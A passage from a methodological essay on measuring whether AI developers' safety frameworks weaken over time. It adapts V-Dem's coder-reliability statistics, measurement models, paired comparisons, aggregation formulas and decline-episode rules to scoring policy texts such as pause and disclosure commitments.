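The calculation also works with more than two coders and with missing ratings. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) explains each step, starting with the simplest case of two coders giving yes-or-no answers. The R package *krippendorffsalpha* can also estimate a confidence interval for alpha by recalculating it on many random resamples of the data. With only 40 versions, that interval will often be wide.

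### What low agreement can mean

When a question is badly written, most coders disagree with one another on many versions, and their notes show that they interpreted the same words differently. The designers should rewrite the question and have all the coders answer it again, as Nakamura and colleagues did with their vague codebook.

If the problem is instead a careless coder, alpha rises sharply when the analyst leaves out that person's ratings, and the coder often rates the same text differently when given it again. The designers can retrain or replace the coder, or use a method that gives the coder's ratings less weight.

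Sometimes coders disagree because a framework's wording supports two readings. The disagreement is then concentrated in a few versions, and coders stick to their answers on a second reading. They may even quote the same sentence to justify different ratings. Meta's condition that a model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophe could easily split a panel this way. Rewriting the question until everyone agreed would hide the ambiguity, so the index should publish how many coders chose each answer.

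Alpha can also be low because coders differ in strictness. Suppose one coder rates four successive versions 4, 3, 3 and 1, and another rates them 3, 2, 2 and 0. Alpha is 0.70, even though the coders agree about every change. In *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) distinguish agreement (giving the same ratings) from reliability (rating consistently relative to other coders across cases). An index of weakening depends more on reliability, so its designers should also calculate alpha for the changes between versions, which would be 1 in this example.

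Neither figure shows that the ratings are right. If every coder misses the same footnote, they will agree perfectly and all be wrong.

### Why a plain average misleads

Suppose three coders give a policy 3, 3 and 2 on the pause question, an average of 2.67. A strict coder then replaces a lenient one who gave it a 3. The company publishes a new version with the same pause clause, and the panel gives it 3, 2 and 1. The average falls to 2.0 although the commitment has not changed. The median would fall further, from 3 to 2. If a lenient coder had replaced a strict one, the average could have hidden a real weakening.

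In V-Dem's data, a country's score could change because different people were rating it, as Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*. Most of V-Dem's first coders rated their country's whole history up to 2012, and some then declined to continue. Before 2020, their replacements generally rated only the years from 2005 onwards. V-Dem now adjusts for these replacements based on how much they differ from the original coders in the years that both groups rated.

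A plain average also gives a careless coder as much weight as a careful one and treats every step on the scale as the same size. On the pause question, the step from 2 to 3 reverses what a developer must do when the evidence is unclear, and there is no reason to think it equals the step from 0 to 1.

### How V-Dem's measurement model works

V-Dem combines its experts' ratings with a measurement model. This is a statistical model that estimates a latent variable together with each coder's strictness and reliability. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as how firmly a framework obliges a company to stop training. The measurement model comes from item response theory, which researchers also use to score exams, and it describes rating as a process with three steps:

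1. Each version has a true value z on a continuous scale. The units are arbitrary, but most values fall between −2 and 2.
2. Coder r reads the text and perceives z plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve, and their typical size is σ_r.
3. The coder has personal cut-points, which are the boundaries between one answer and the next, and gives the answer whose range contains the perceived value.

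It follows that the chance of coder r giving level k is

P(level k) = Φ(τ_{r,k} − β_r z) − Φ(τ_{r,k−1} − β_r z)

The symbols mean the following:

- Φ(x) is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below x. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.
- β_r is the coder's reliability and equals 1/σ_r. A coder who makes small errors has a large β. If β is close to 0, the ratings hardly depend on the text.
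- τ_{r,k} is the coder's cut-point between level k and the level above, multiplied by β_r. On a scale from 0 to 4, each coder has four cut-points. The bottom of level 0 is minus infinity and the top of level 4 is plus infinity, so the chances of the five answers add up to 1.

The first term is the chance that the coder's perception falls below the top of level k, and the second is the chance that it falls below the bottom. Subtracting the second from the first gives the chance that it falls within level k.

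Suppose a coder has cut-points τ of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and a β of 1, and she is rating a version with a z of 0.8. The correct rating by her own standards is 3, but her chance of giving it is only Φ(0.7) − Φ(−0.3), or 38 percent. If her errors were a third as large, β would be 3, each τ would triple, and her chance of giving a 3 would be Φ(2.1) − Φ(−0.9), or 80 percent.

In practice, analysts know only the ratings, so software has to estimate z, β and τ together. V-Dem uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior (a statement of which values are plausible before anyone looks at the ratings) and updates it with the ratings. The result is 1,800 simulated draws for each unknown quantity. The better a value fits both the ratings and the prior, the more often it appears among the draws.

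**Pooling the cut-points.** A coder who has rated only a few cases provides little information about her cut-points. V-Dem therefore assumes that they are probably close to the average for coders of the same country, and that each country's average is probably close to the world average. Her estimated cut-points start near her country's average and depend more on her own ratings as she gives more of them. Statisticians call this partial pooling. How strongly to pool is a judgement, and Pemstein and colleagues describe V-Dem's setting as somewhat arbitrary, though they reached it after much experimentation. An index of AI companies has no countries to group coders by, so it could pool all coders towards the panel's average.

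**Using vignettes.** In the measurement model, an anchoring vignette is like any other case with an unknown z, except that many coders rate it. If most of the panel gives a vignette a 3 and one coder gives it a 1, that coder's cut-points are probably higher than the others'. Analysts learn most about the cut-points near a vignette's value, so the vignettes for each question should be spread along the scale. The method assumes that coders share an understanding of each vignette and apply the same standards to it as to real cases. Marquardt and Pemstein caution that coders may not share that understanding.

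**Reading an uncertainty interval.** For each score, V-Dem publishes the median of the measurement model's draws and an interval that contains 68 percent of them. If the model's assumptions hold, the true value has a 68 percent chance of lying inside the interval. The interval is wider when fewer coders rate a case or they disagree more.

V-Dem's *Methodology* treats two scores as really different if their intervals don't overlap. Pemstein and colleagues consider this a reasonable rule of thumb, but recommend using the draws to estimate the chance of a change. For two versions of a framework, an analyst would count the share of draws in which the new version has a lower z than the old one. This is better because an error in a coder's cut-points affects both versions in the same direction, so the intervals can overlap even when the new version is almost certainly weaker.

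### The replacement example again

The table below gives invented cut-points for the coders in the earlier example. All four have a β of 1. Coder A is the lenient one who leaves, and coder D is the strict one who replaces her. Coder C has typical standards.

| Coder | Between 0 and 1 | Between 1 and 2 | Between 2 and 3 | Between 3 and 4 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (leaves) | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
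| B | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3 |
| C | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| D (joins) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

A's 3 and D's 1 both mean that the policy lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so replacing one rating with the other changes nothing. If the calculation starts from a standard bell curve for z, the estimate is 0.12 for both the old panel and the new one, with a 68 percent interval from about −0.4 to 0.6. That estimate is a 2 by coder C's typical standards, and the chance that the true value lies in C's range for a 2 is about two in three.

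The match is exact only because of the numbers in the table, and the example assumes everyone's cut-points are known. If the analysts knew nothing about D and gave him C's cut-points, the estimate for the unchanged policy would fall from 0.12 to −0.12. They can learn how strict he is only from his ratings of vignettes and older versions. Even then, pooling might slow them down, because his cut-points are a full unit above C's. That gap would be unusually large under V-Dem's settings, so they would need many ratings before their estimates of his cut-points moved that far.

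Pemstein and colleagues found that starting every case from the same prior pulled some countries in V-Dem towards the middle of the scale, including northern European ones that received perfect ratings year after year. These countries had too little overlap with the rest of the data to counteract this pull. V-Dem therefore starts each case from the average of its raw ratings. In the replacement example, this would bring back part of the false decline, so V-Dem needs a separate correction for replacement coders. An index whose coders all rate everything can avoid the problem by using the same prior for every version.

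The measurement model has a more worrying weakness with legal text. It gives less weight to coders whose ratings don't follow the same pattern as everyone else's, because it assumes that the average coder is unbiased after adjusting for strictness. But if eleven coders overlook an exception in a definition and the twelfth finds it, the twelfth is right. Over many versions, a coder this careful could get a low β. The coders should therefore hold their meeting to correct factual mistakes before anyone fits the model.

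The method also cannot detect when all coders change their standards in the same way. Knutsen and colleagues concede that V-Dem's measurement model probably could not adjust if all of a country's experts became stricter when rating the same years.

### Tests with simulated coders

Real ratings can't show whether the measurement model is more accurate than an average, because nobody knows the true values. Marquardt and Pemstein therefore used simulated ratings. They started with V-Dem's question on political killings, which 1,171 experts had answered for 174 countries, and treated the experts' average ratings as the true values. They then generated new ratings from simulated coders with known faults, keeping the real pattern of who had rated which country and year.

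The simulated coders' reliability varied not at all, moderately or a great deal. Their cut-points were either identical or differed in one of three ways: by a constant amount, at random from one cut-point to the next, or at random but always towards strictness or always towards leniency. Each kind of difference was either medium or large. Combining these options gave 21 set-ups, and the researchers ran each three times. In the worst set-ups for reliability, about 18 percent of coders tended to give higher ratings to cases with lower true values.

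They then compared plain averages with six measurement models, some of which allowed coders to differ in strictness, reliability or both. They also tested Aldrich–McKelvey scaling, an older method that assumes each coder shifts or stretches the whole scale evenly. They measured accuracy by the average squared distance between the estimates and the true values.

| How the coders differed | Averages compared with the better measurement models |
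|---|---|
| Little in strictness or reliability | About equally accurate |
| Greatly in reliability | Less accurate |
| Greatly in individual cut-points | Generally less accurate |
| By a large constant amount of strictness | Less accurate; models with a single strictness figure per coder did best |
| Moderately in reliability and a little in strictness, with far more overlap between coders | About equally accurate |

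Measurement models that let both cut-points and reliability vary by coder were the safest choice overall. They did about as well as averages when the coders were good, and usually better when they weren't. They also generally did better than Aldrich–McKelvey scaling.

These simulations gave the measurement models an advantage, because the simulated coders turned perceptions into ratings in much the way the models assume. *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2021), a later study, also generated ratings by the Aldrich–McKelvey process and tried a different spread of true values. Averages were again about as accurate as measurement models when coders made small errors, and less accurate when they made large ones. Medians usually did worse than averages. Measurement models without partial pooling never did better than those with it, probably because most coders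 had rated too few cases for the models to estimate each coder's rating habits separately.

Both researchers helped to build V-Dem's measurement model, so they had some stake in the outcome, but they reported plainly where averages did as well. Their results suggest that averages will probably work nearly as well as the model for AI commitments if coders use the same detailed codebook and rate every version. The model becomes more useful when coders leave, miss versions or vary a lot in how careful they are. An index should include both the average and the model's estimate for every question. If the two differ on whether a commitment weakened, someone should find out which coders are responsible before announcing anything.

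### What twelve coders and forty versions can support

The simulated data in the 2021 study covered 26,120 combinations of country and year, whereas an index of safety frameworks might have only 40 versions. If 12 coders each rated every version on one question, they would produce 480 ratings. From these, the full measurement model would have to estimate 100 unknowns: 40 values of z, 12 reliabilities and 48 cut-points.

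Nearly five ratings per unknown may sound like plenty, but the ratings will not be spread evenly. If only two versions are strict enough to deserve a 4, there is very little evidence about where each coder draws the line between 3 and 4. The estimate will then mostly reflect the panel's average. A simpler version, which Marquardt and Pemstein also tested, gives all coders the same cut-points and each coder one figure for leniency, κ_r:

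P(level k) = Φ(τ_k − κ_r − β_r z) − Φ(τ_{k−1} − κ_r − β_r z)

This reduces the unknowns to 68. It is a sensible default for such a small dataset, but it will mislead if a coder is stricter at one end of the scale than at the other. The designers should also fit the full version and report any conclusions that differ between the two.

Even 40 versions may contain much less information than 40 independent texts would. V-Dem's experts often judge a long stable period as a whole, so counting every year separately would make them look more reliable than they are. V-Dem therefore merges any stretch in which no expert changed a rating into a single observation. Anthropic's policy raises the same problem because the company revises it often and leaves many clauses unchanged each time. Twelve identical ratings of five copies of one clause should count as evidence of agreement on one clause, not five.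 Apart from the hidden repeats that check consistency, coders should rate each distinct wording once, along with the definitions and exceptions it depends on, and that rating can then apply to every version that contains it.

Even with so little data, an index of weakening should not assume that each version resembles the one before, because that would blur the sudden changes the index is supposed to catch. V-Dem tried this assumption with consecutive years. Germany's high scores after the war pulled up the estimates for the years of the Holocaust, although every expert had put those years in the lowest category for political killings, and V-Dem gave up the approach.

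The best protection for a small dataset is to have every coder rate every version. Suppose one group of coders rates only the versions published before 2026, and another group rates only the later ones. Take any number c. Add c to the z of every later version, and add β_r c to the cut-points of every coder in the second group. Then

(τ_{r,k} + β_r c) − β_r (z + c) = τ_{r,k} − β_r z

The ratings fit equally well whether the later policies are weak or the later coders are strict, so only the prior or vignettes can help to decide between the two. The same problem arises if each coder rates only one company. In the V-Dem data that Marquardt and Pemstein used in 2018, 18 percent of observations had no direct link to another country through a shared coder. When there were no such links, the measurement models were still more accurate than averages, but they made substantial errors if coders differed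 greatly in strictness.

More coders can't make up for the small number of companies. Suppose a perfect panel finds that four of twelve companies weakened their pause commitments. That result is exact for those twelve, but it is a very imprecise estimate of how often AI developers in general do this. If the twelve were a random sample of developers, the 95 percent interval would run from about 14 to 61 percent. They aren't, so even that interval probably understates the uncertainty. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the index about particular commitments, but very little about what sort of company tends to weaken them.

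### Comparing versions in pairs

A coder can also look at two versions side by side and say which is stricter. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns many such choices into a scale. Each version i has a strictness s_i, and

P(a coder judges i stricter than j) = e^{s_i} / (e^{s_i} + e^{s_j})

If versions i and j are equally strict, the chance that a coder judges i the stricter one is 50 percent. The chance rises to 73 percent if i's strictness, s_i, is higher than s_j by 1, and to 88 percent if it is higher by 2. Only the differences in strictness matter, so 40 versions involve 39 unknowns, and there are no cut-points to estimate. Two coders who disagree about whether a clause deserves a 3 or a 2 can still agree that the new version demands less than the old one.

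V-Dem is looking into paired comparisons for similar reasons. Pemstein and colleagues point out that ranking two cases takes less mental effort than placing each on a scale, and that experts may be able to rank cases they would struggle to score. They also cite earlier work in which even non-experts' paired rankings produced reasonable scales of political institutions.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of versions. Anthropic's nine published policy versions make 36 pairs, while 40 versions would make 780. Coders can measure weakening by comparing only versions from the same company, but this puts each company on a separate scale. Comparing companies also requires some pairs with versions from two different companies.

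Small panels also leave a lot of uncertainty. If nine of twelve coders judge the old version stricter, the estimated difference is ln(9/3), or 1.10. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.4, so the two versions could still be equally strict. Comparing both with other versions would narrow the interval.

The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of a difference from how consistently coders notice it. If a company extends a reporting deadline from three months to four, all twelve coders will see that the rule is looser. If it rewrites its pause commitment in complicated language, the panel may split nine to three. The model would then assign a larger difference to the trivial deadline change. When all the coders agree, the estimated difference is infinite. A prior that makes huge differences unlikely would keep the estimate finite, but the deadline change would still get the larger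 one.

Paired comparison is therefore good for finding the direction of a change but measures its size poorly. It is the better choice when coders agree about direction but not about levels, or when a pilot study has too few versions to estimate any coder's cut-points. It also helps when the answer scale is too coarse to register a change, as with the early broadening of Anthropic's exception for reckless rivals. The 0–4 scale is better for showing whether a duty to stop exists and how much of it remains.

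An index could score every distinct wording on the scale and add paired comparisons where a company's successive wordings get the same score. Coders should see the two texts in random order and without dates, as in the rest of the coding. They should be able to answer that neither is stricter, which analysts can count as half a vote for each text. They should compare the texts on one question at a time, so that the index's designers decide how to weigh one duty against another.

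## Turning indicators into one score and deciding whether it has fallen

Aggregation, the last of Munck and Verkuilen's three tasks, involves weighing one duty against another. Every formula for doing this depends on an assumption about the concept being measured. Adding scores implies that a gain in one area can make up for a loss in another. Multiplying them implies that each area counts only as far as the others are present. Taking the lowest score implies that a framework is only as strong as its weakest part.

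Suppose a framework has five components: testing, security, disclosure, oversight and the pause commitment. Each component combines several related indicators and is scored from 0 (the text requires nothing) to 1 (it requires everything the codebook covers). The framework scores 0.9 on all five. A revision then lowers the pause commitment's score to 0.2 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

| Rule | Before | After | What it assumes |
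|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.76 | Strong components make up for a weak one |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.13 | Every component is necessary |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.20 | Only the weakest component matters |

The framework's score falls slightly if the coders' ratings are averaged, but by more than three quarters if the same ratings are multiplied.

The product makes an evenly good framework look mediocre. Five components at 0.9 give a score of 0.59, and adding a sixth at 0.9 would lower it to 0.53. Taking the fifth root of the five-component product, which gives the geometric mean, fixes this. The score is then 0.90, and it falls to 0.67 if one component drops to 0.2. The minimum ignores everything except the worst component, so it would stay at 0.2 even if the other four later fell to 0.3. It also exaggerates random error. If all five components are truly at 0.8 and each rating has a typical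 error of 0.05, the lowest rating will average about 0.74.

Multiplying indicators also requires a true zero, meaning that a company has none of what the indicator measures. If 0 means only "the worst of the twelve companies", a company with a modest but genuine duty could get an overall score of 0 just because the others did better.

Giving every indicator equal weight is also a choice. Knutsen and colleagues criticise the Little and Meng index for weighting its twelve indicators equally, so that a country without term limits loses as much as one where nobody can vote. Many high-quality parliamentary democracies have no term limits. Designers of an AI index could make this mistake by accident if they wrote six questions about testing and one about pausing, because a plain average would give testing six sevenths of the weight. They should first combine the questions within each component,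 then decide openly how much each component counts.

### V-Dem's compromise

V-Dem's electoral democracy index has five components: elected officials (E), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S) and freedom of expression (X). The formula is half a product and half a weighted average:

index = ½ (E × C × A × S × X) + ½ (E/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4)

*V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) defends both multiplying the components and averaging them. The reason to multiply is that universal suffrage hardly matters if the government bans opposition candidates or rigs the count. The reason to average is that a country that denies some people the vote is less undemocratic if they can still strike, protest and read a free press, as they could in Switzerland before 1971 but not in Mussolini's Italy. V-Dem's researchers had no strong reason to prefer either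 argument, so they gave the product and the average equal weight. In the average, elected officials and suffrage count half as much as the other components because a country can score highly on them by meeting formal requirements.

With equal weights inside the average, the same kind of formula would take the framework in the example from 0.75 to 0.45.

Coppedge and colleagues also report that their formula correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with several alternatives, including a pure product and a pure average. These correlations are high because countries that do well on one component usually do well on the others. But as the table shows, the formulas give different results when a company drops its pause commitment and keeps everything else. Anyone building an index of weakening should therefore compare formulas on changes between versions as well as on levels.

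### Can transparency make up for a lost pause commitment?

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy weakened a commitment to pause and added disclosure requirements. Whether the new requirements partly compensate for the weaker commitment depends on what disclosure can achieve.

The argument for giving some credit resembles the Swiss example. If a company may continue training but must publish a full account of the danger, employees, customers and governments get information they can act on, which they wouldn't get from a company that promised neither to pause nor to publish. Disclosure also applies to ordinary models, whereas a pause commitment matters only in a situation that may never arise. If Karnofsky is right that a mandatory pause puts pressure on staff to find that models are safe, removing it could also lead them to report the evidence more honestly.

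But disclosure helps only if someone who reads it has the power and will to intervene in time. The developer also writes the report and may redact it. If every rival is racing and regulators are weak, a company could accurately describe a serious risk and continue anyway.

The two duties also depend on each other. Without disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a model has reached the level at which the company promised to pause, so a secret pause commitment is worth less than a visible one. This favours a formula that includes some multiplication, because a plain average would give disclosure on its own more than the partial credit it deserves.

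V-Dem has a formula for a similar problem, which it uses to combine electoral democracy with a further quality such as public deliberation. Written for a pause commitment P and disclosure D, it would be:

score = 0.25 P^1.585 + 0.25 D + 0.5 (P^1.585 × D)

V-Dem chose the exponent, 1.585, so that a country scoring 0.5 on the electoral scale and 1 on the other quality gets 0.5 overall. Suppose a company's pause commitment falls from 1 to 0.5 while its disclosure rises from 0.5 to 1. The plain average stays at 0.75, but the formula's result falls from 0.63 to 0.50. Coppedge and colleagues call their choice of exponent tentative, and there is no particular reason to think it suits AI companies. Choosing a better one would require evidence on how often published risk reports have led anyone to delay or withdraw a model.

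### Letting the ratings set the weights

Another option is to estimate the weights from the data. Factor analysis treats the indicators as symptoms of one latent variable, θ:

x_j = λ_j θ + e_j

Here x_j is the score on indicator j, λ_j is its loading (how closely it follows θ), and e_j is the part of the score that no other indicator shares. If x_j and θ both have a variance of 1, e_j has a variance of 1 − λ_j². The larger this variance is, the less the indicator influences the estimate of θ.

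V-Dem uses a Bayesian version to build three of the five components in its main formula from expert-coded indicators. *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (V-Dem, 2026) lists the unshared part of each indicator. It is only 2 percent for the autonomy of opposition parties, which moves almost exactly with the rest of its component. For election violence by people outside the government it is 64 percent, so that indicator has much less weight in the score for clean elections.

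Factor analysis makes sense for symptoms of a single condition, but a pause commitment and a duty to publish are separate things. If companies tend to swap one for the other, the two will be negatively correlated. Factor analysis could then give the pause commitment no weight, or even a negative weight, so that dropping it would raise the score. With about a dozen companies, a few unusual frameworks could also determine all the loadings. The method is safer within a component, for example to combine several questions about how independent outside reviewers are.

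The greater benefit of latent-variable methods is that they show how uncertain a score is. Polity gives a country a single number with no margin of error. Treier and Jackman (2008), in *Democracy as a Latent Variable*, fitted a measurement model to Polity's indicators and found considerable error in the resulting scale. They concluded that many researchers had been too confident in the scale, and that the error affected studies using democracy to explain something else. Using an index of AI commitments to test whether weaker frameworks lead to more accidents would raise the same problem, because random error in the score usually makes such a relationship look weaker than it is.

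### Combining whole indices

The same approach can combine finished indices. Pemstein, Meserve and Melton (2010), in *Democratic Compromise*, treated ten existing democracy scales as imperfect raters and estimated the level of democracy behind their ratings. The resulting Unified Democracy Scores have a margin of error for every country and year. The paper reports that each score is at least as reliable as the best of the ten scales. The method also estimates how reliable each scale is and matches the levels of one scale to those of another.

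*Replicating and extending the UD scores*, a guide to a software package for democracy data, reproduces the 2011 release almost perfectly. The older measures it uses have loadings of 0.90 to 0.99, and one latent variable accounts for 92 percent of their variance. The scales therefore agree very closely, but the loadings can't show whether they agree because they are accurate or because their makers read the same histories and repeated the same mistakes.

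This matters because a combination reduces error only as far as the errors are independent. If n trackers each have a typical error of σ, and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √([1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n)

Averaging four trackers that each have a typical error of 0.25 halves the error to 0.125 if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9 because three trackers copy the fourth, averaging reduces the error only to 0.24. A latent-variable model that assumes independence would make things worse, because it would treat copied scores as independent agreement and produce a narrow margin of error around a shared mistake.

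Anyone combining trackers of AI commitments should first trace where each one gets its entries. Two trackers that take their list of policy changes from the Midas Project's Watchtower are close to being one source. The trackers also need to measure the same thing, which a log of violations and a comparison of published texts do not.

### When a decline begins and ends

A score that falls slowly raises the question of when the decline started. Researchers at V-Dem answer it with a fixed rule, which Maerz, Edgell and colleagues (2023), in *Episodes of regime transformation*, apply to the electoral democracy index:

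- A possible episode of decline starts in a year when the score falls by at least 0.01.
- It counts only if the total fall reaches at least 0.10.
- It ends if the score rises by 0.03 or more in one year, rises by 0.10 over five years, or goes five years without another fall of at least 0.01.
- The last year of the episode is the last one with a fall of at least 0.01 before any of these happens.

Suppose a country's yearly scores are 0.80, 0.78, 0.76, 0.76, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.73. No single fall exceeds 0.04, so a rule based on large yearly drops might miss the decline. Under the V-Dem rule, the episode begins with the fall to 0.78 and ends at 0.69, a total fall of 0.11, because the score then rises to 0.73. By the same rule, Turkey's decline began in 2007, seven years before democracy there broke down.

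Maerz and colleagues found 253 episodes of decline between 1900 and 2019. They set the thresholds by checking the results against what happened in particular countries, and they published software that lets anyone try different thresholds. In *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020) chose the five-year limit because most countries hold elections about that often.

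Fixed cut-offs are still open to criticism. Maerz and colleagues say it is unrealistic to assume that a change of 0.05 means the same in Saudi Arabia, which scored 0.02 in 2019, as in Denmark, which scored 0.90. But their rule requires a fall of 0.10 everywhere, and a country at 0.08 can't fall that far. The rule also treats a fall of 0.10 the same way whether the experts nearly all agree or hardly agree.

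Whether a score counts as having fallen depends heavily on the rule used to define a decline. Pelke and Croissant (2021), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Autocratization Episodes*, compared 26 ways of identifying periods of democratic decline and found major inconsistencies between them. They recommend V-Dem's electoral or liberal democracy index with a 10 percent threshold, partly because V-Dem's data let researchers check whether a change might be noise.

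An index of AI commitments shouldn't borrow these numbers. The oldest safety framework dates from September 2023, so no company could have completed five quiet years yet. A limit of one year would fit better, since SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least annually. The running total is worth keeping because it catches a series of small cuts. The designers should set the thresholds before they see the scores and report how the results change under stricter and looser ones.

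### Is the fall larger than its error?

Knutsen and colleagues account for uncertainty by calling a change clear only if the 95 percent interval for the change itself excludes zero. Between 2012 and 2022, electoral democracy clearly declined in 32 countries and clearly improved in 11. In more than 100 others, there was no clear change in either direction. Those countries may have been stable or may have changed by less than the method could detect.

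The interval for a change depends on whether the errors in the two scores are related. If the old score has a standard error (its typical random error) of s₁, the new one has s₂, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, then

standard error of the change = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ s₁ s₂)

Suppose a framework's score on the measurement model's scale falls by 0.4, and both scores have a standard error of 0.25.

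| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the change | 95% interval for the change | Chance that the score really fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | −1.09 to +0.29 | 87% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | −0.71 to −0.09 | 99% |

The last column assumes a bell curve and no prior expectation about the change. In the first row, the framework may well not have weakened. In the second, it almost certainly has, although each individual score is as uncertain as in the first.

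Errors become correlated when the same coders misjudge both versions in the same way, as when a strict coder rates both too low. Much of that correlation disappears if a different panel rates the new version. The same coders should therefore rate the old and new versions in the same round, so that their standards don't drift between ratings. An index that uses a fresh panel for the new version may need several times as many coders to detect the same fall. In this example, it would need five times as many to reduce the standard error from 0.35 to 0.16, even if all the error came from the coders and shrank as their number grew.

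Readers can't work out the correlation between the errors in two scores from their published margins of error, so the index should include an interval for every change. Analysts can calculate the whole index in each draw from the measurement model, subtract the old score from the new one within that draw, and take the interval from the resulting differences. This also carries the uncertainty about individual questions through the aggregation formula. V-Dem offers its draws for download.

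### Re-scoring the past

Revising a codebook question can create a false decline. If the designers split a score of 2 on the pause question into two levels because it covers too many different clauses, a framework could get a lower score even though its text hasn't changed. The designers can prevent this by having coders rate every old version again under the new question, then replacing the whole series. At five minutes per rating, 40 versions would take each coder a little over three hours. If that is impossible, coders should at least rate a sample under both codebooks to show how much of the shift comes from the new question.

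Changing the statistical model can also change old scores. In 2025 the team behind the World Governance Indicators, which include a measure of political voice and accountability, rebuilt its model and recomputed every estimate back to 1996. *Replicating and extending the UD scores* warns that the new figures are not comparable with the old ones, and its software keeps the earlier series under a separate name. An AI index that changes its model should likewise keep its earlier scores under a separate name and warn readers not to compare them with the new ones.

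Latent scores can also shift because the sample has changed. Analysts usually set the average to zero, so a score describes a case relative to all the others. When the same guide's model included more years from less democratic periods, countries in later years scored higher without having changed. In an AI index, adding five companies with thin frameworks would raise every other company's score. The designers can prevent this by setting zero at the average of a fixed set of framework versions, such as all those in force at the end of 2025.

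Corrections by individual coders are a smaller problem, at least at V-Dem. Knutsen and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 releases and found that fewer than 1.4 percent of experts had changed any of their earlier scores on the 23 indicators examined. This suggests that the experts' judgements are stable, though it may also mean that they seldom reread their old answers. Whenever an old score changes, the index should include a note on whether the cause was a factual correction, a different coder, a new question or a new model. Otherwise a company could reasonably ask why its 2024 policy received a lower score in the 2027 release than it had before.

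### One score or several

Some of the best-resourced projects choose not to produce a single score. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes data on several attributes of democracy going back to 1975, but deliberately includes no overall index (*GSoD Indices Technical Procedures Guide*, 2026). V-Dem publishes five democracy indices, but gave up on full indices for two further principles, majority rule and consensus, because it found no coherent and defensible way to measure them.

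Event data are even harder to reduce to one number. Baron and colleagues point out that their dataset counts a successful coup and a crackdown on a protest as one event each. A simple count of policy changes has the same defect.

A single score does little harm when every component moves in the same direction, because any sensible formula will show whether the framework has weakened or strengthened. Separate scores are better when components move in opposite directions, or when some have much poorer evidence than others. Companies often strengthen one duty while weakening another, so the index should mainly report a score and interval for each component.

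Journalists will want one number anyway, and if the index doesn't supply it they may average the components themselves. The designers can help by publishing the weight at which the answer changes. Suppose a revision lowers a company's pause commitment from 0.75 to 0.50 and raises its disclosure from 0.40 to 0.70. If w is the weight on the pause commitment and 1 − w the weight on disclosure, the change in the weighted average is

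−0.25w + 0.30(1 − w) = 0.30 − 0.55w

This is negative when w is above about 0.55. Readers should conclude that the framework has weakened overall if they think the pause commitment deserves more weight than that, and that it has strengthened if they think it deserves less.

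## Testing whether a measured decline is real

When the interval for a change excludes zero, random error is unlikely to explain the fall in the score. The fall may still not be real, because the score would also drop if all the coders became stricter over the same years.

In early 2023, Andrew Little and Anne Meng circulated a paper suggesting that changes in experts' standards could explain part of the world's apparent democratic decline, and political scientists have argued about it since. The size of that decline depends on how countries are weighted. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* puts democracy for the average person back at its 1978 level, using an average that gives populous countries more weight. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, weights 167 countries equally. On that basis, V-Dem's electoral democracy index fell only from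 0.53 in 2012 to 0.49 in 2022, a drop small enough that a slight change in the experts' standards could produce it.

### What Little and Meng measured

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked for indicators that any qualified person with the right information would code the same way, such as who won an election. They focused on elections because leaders who ban opposition parties or control the media are usually trying to stay in power. If more leaders were succeeding at this, incumbents should be losing less often.

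| Indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| How often the incumbent's party loses | Rose from 1980 to 2000, then no clear change |
| Winners' share of votes and seats | Generally fell from 1980 onwards |
| Elections in which several parties may compete (0 to 1) | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Constitutional limits on leaders | Term limits flat in recent decades; rules for removing and replacing leaders slightly more common |
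| Attempts to evade term limits | 60 attempts in 234 cases from 2000 to 2018, with no clear trend |
| Journalists in jail | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

Little and Meng averaged twelve indicators into a simple index, leaving out attacks on journalists. The index generally kept rising slowly after 2000, while the V-Dem and Freedom House averages declined modestly. Weighting countries by population made the index fall from about 2018, but that result depended heavily on India and China. Little and Meng accepted that particular countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, had become less democratic, but they disputed the evidence for a large worldwide decline.

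### Two explanations for the gap

Little and Meng built two formal models to explain why the experts' scores fell while the factual indicators did not. In the first, all coders receive a common shock to the information they use, such as a surge of news about democratic backsliding. It follows that

change in average score = real change in democracy + change in the shared bias

The shared bias could grow for several reasons. Mobile phones and social media expose more abuses, so coders may hear of more even if leaders commit no more than before. Coders' standards may rise. Experts who worry about democracy at home, especially in the United States, may start looking for the same pattern elsewhere. Coders could in principle correct for heavier coverage, but people are generally bad at this. In one dataset, the average number of reported backsliding events per affected country more than doubled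 between 2000 and 2018, which could reflect more reporting, more backsliding, or both.

V-Dem's measurement model can't separate the two terms in the equation, because it corrects for differences between coders but not for a drift they share.

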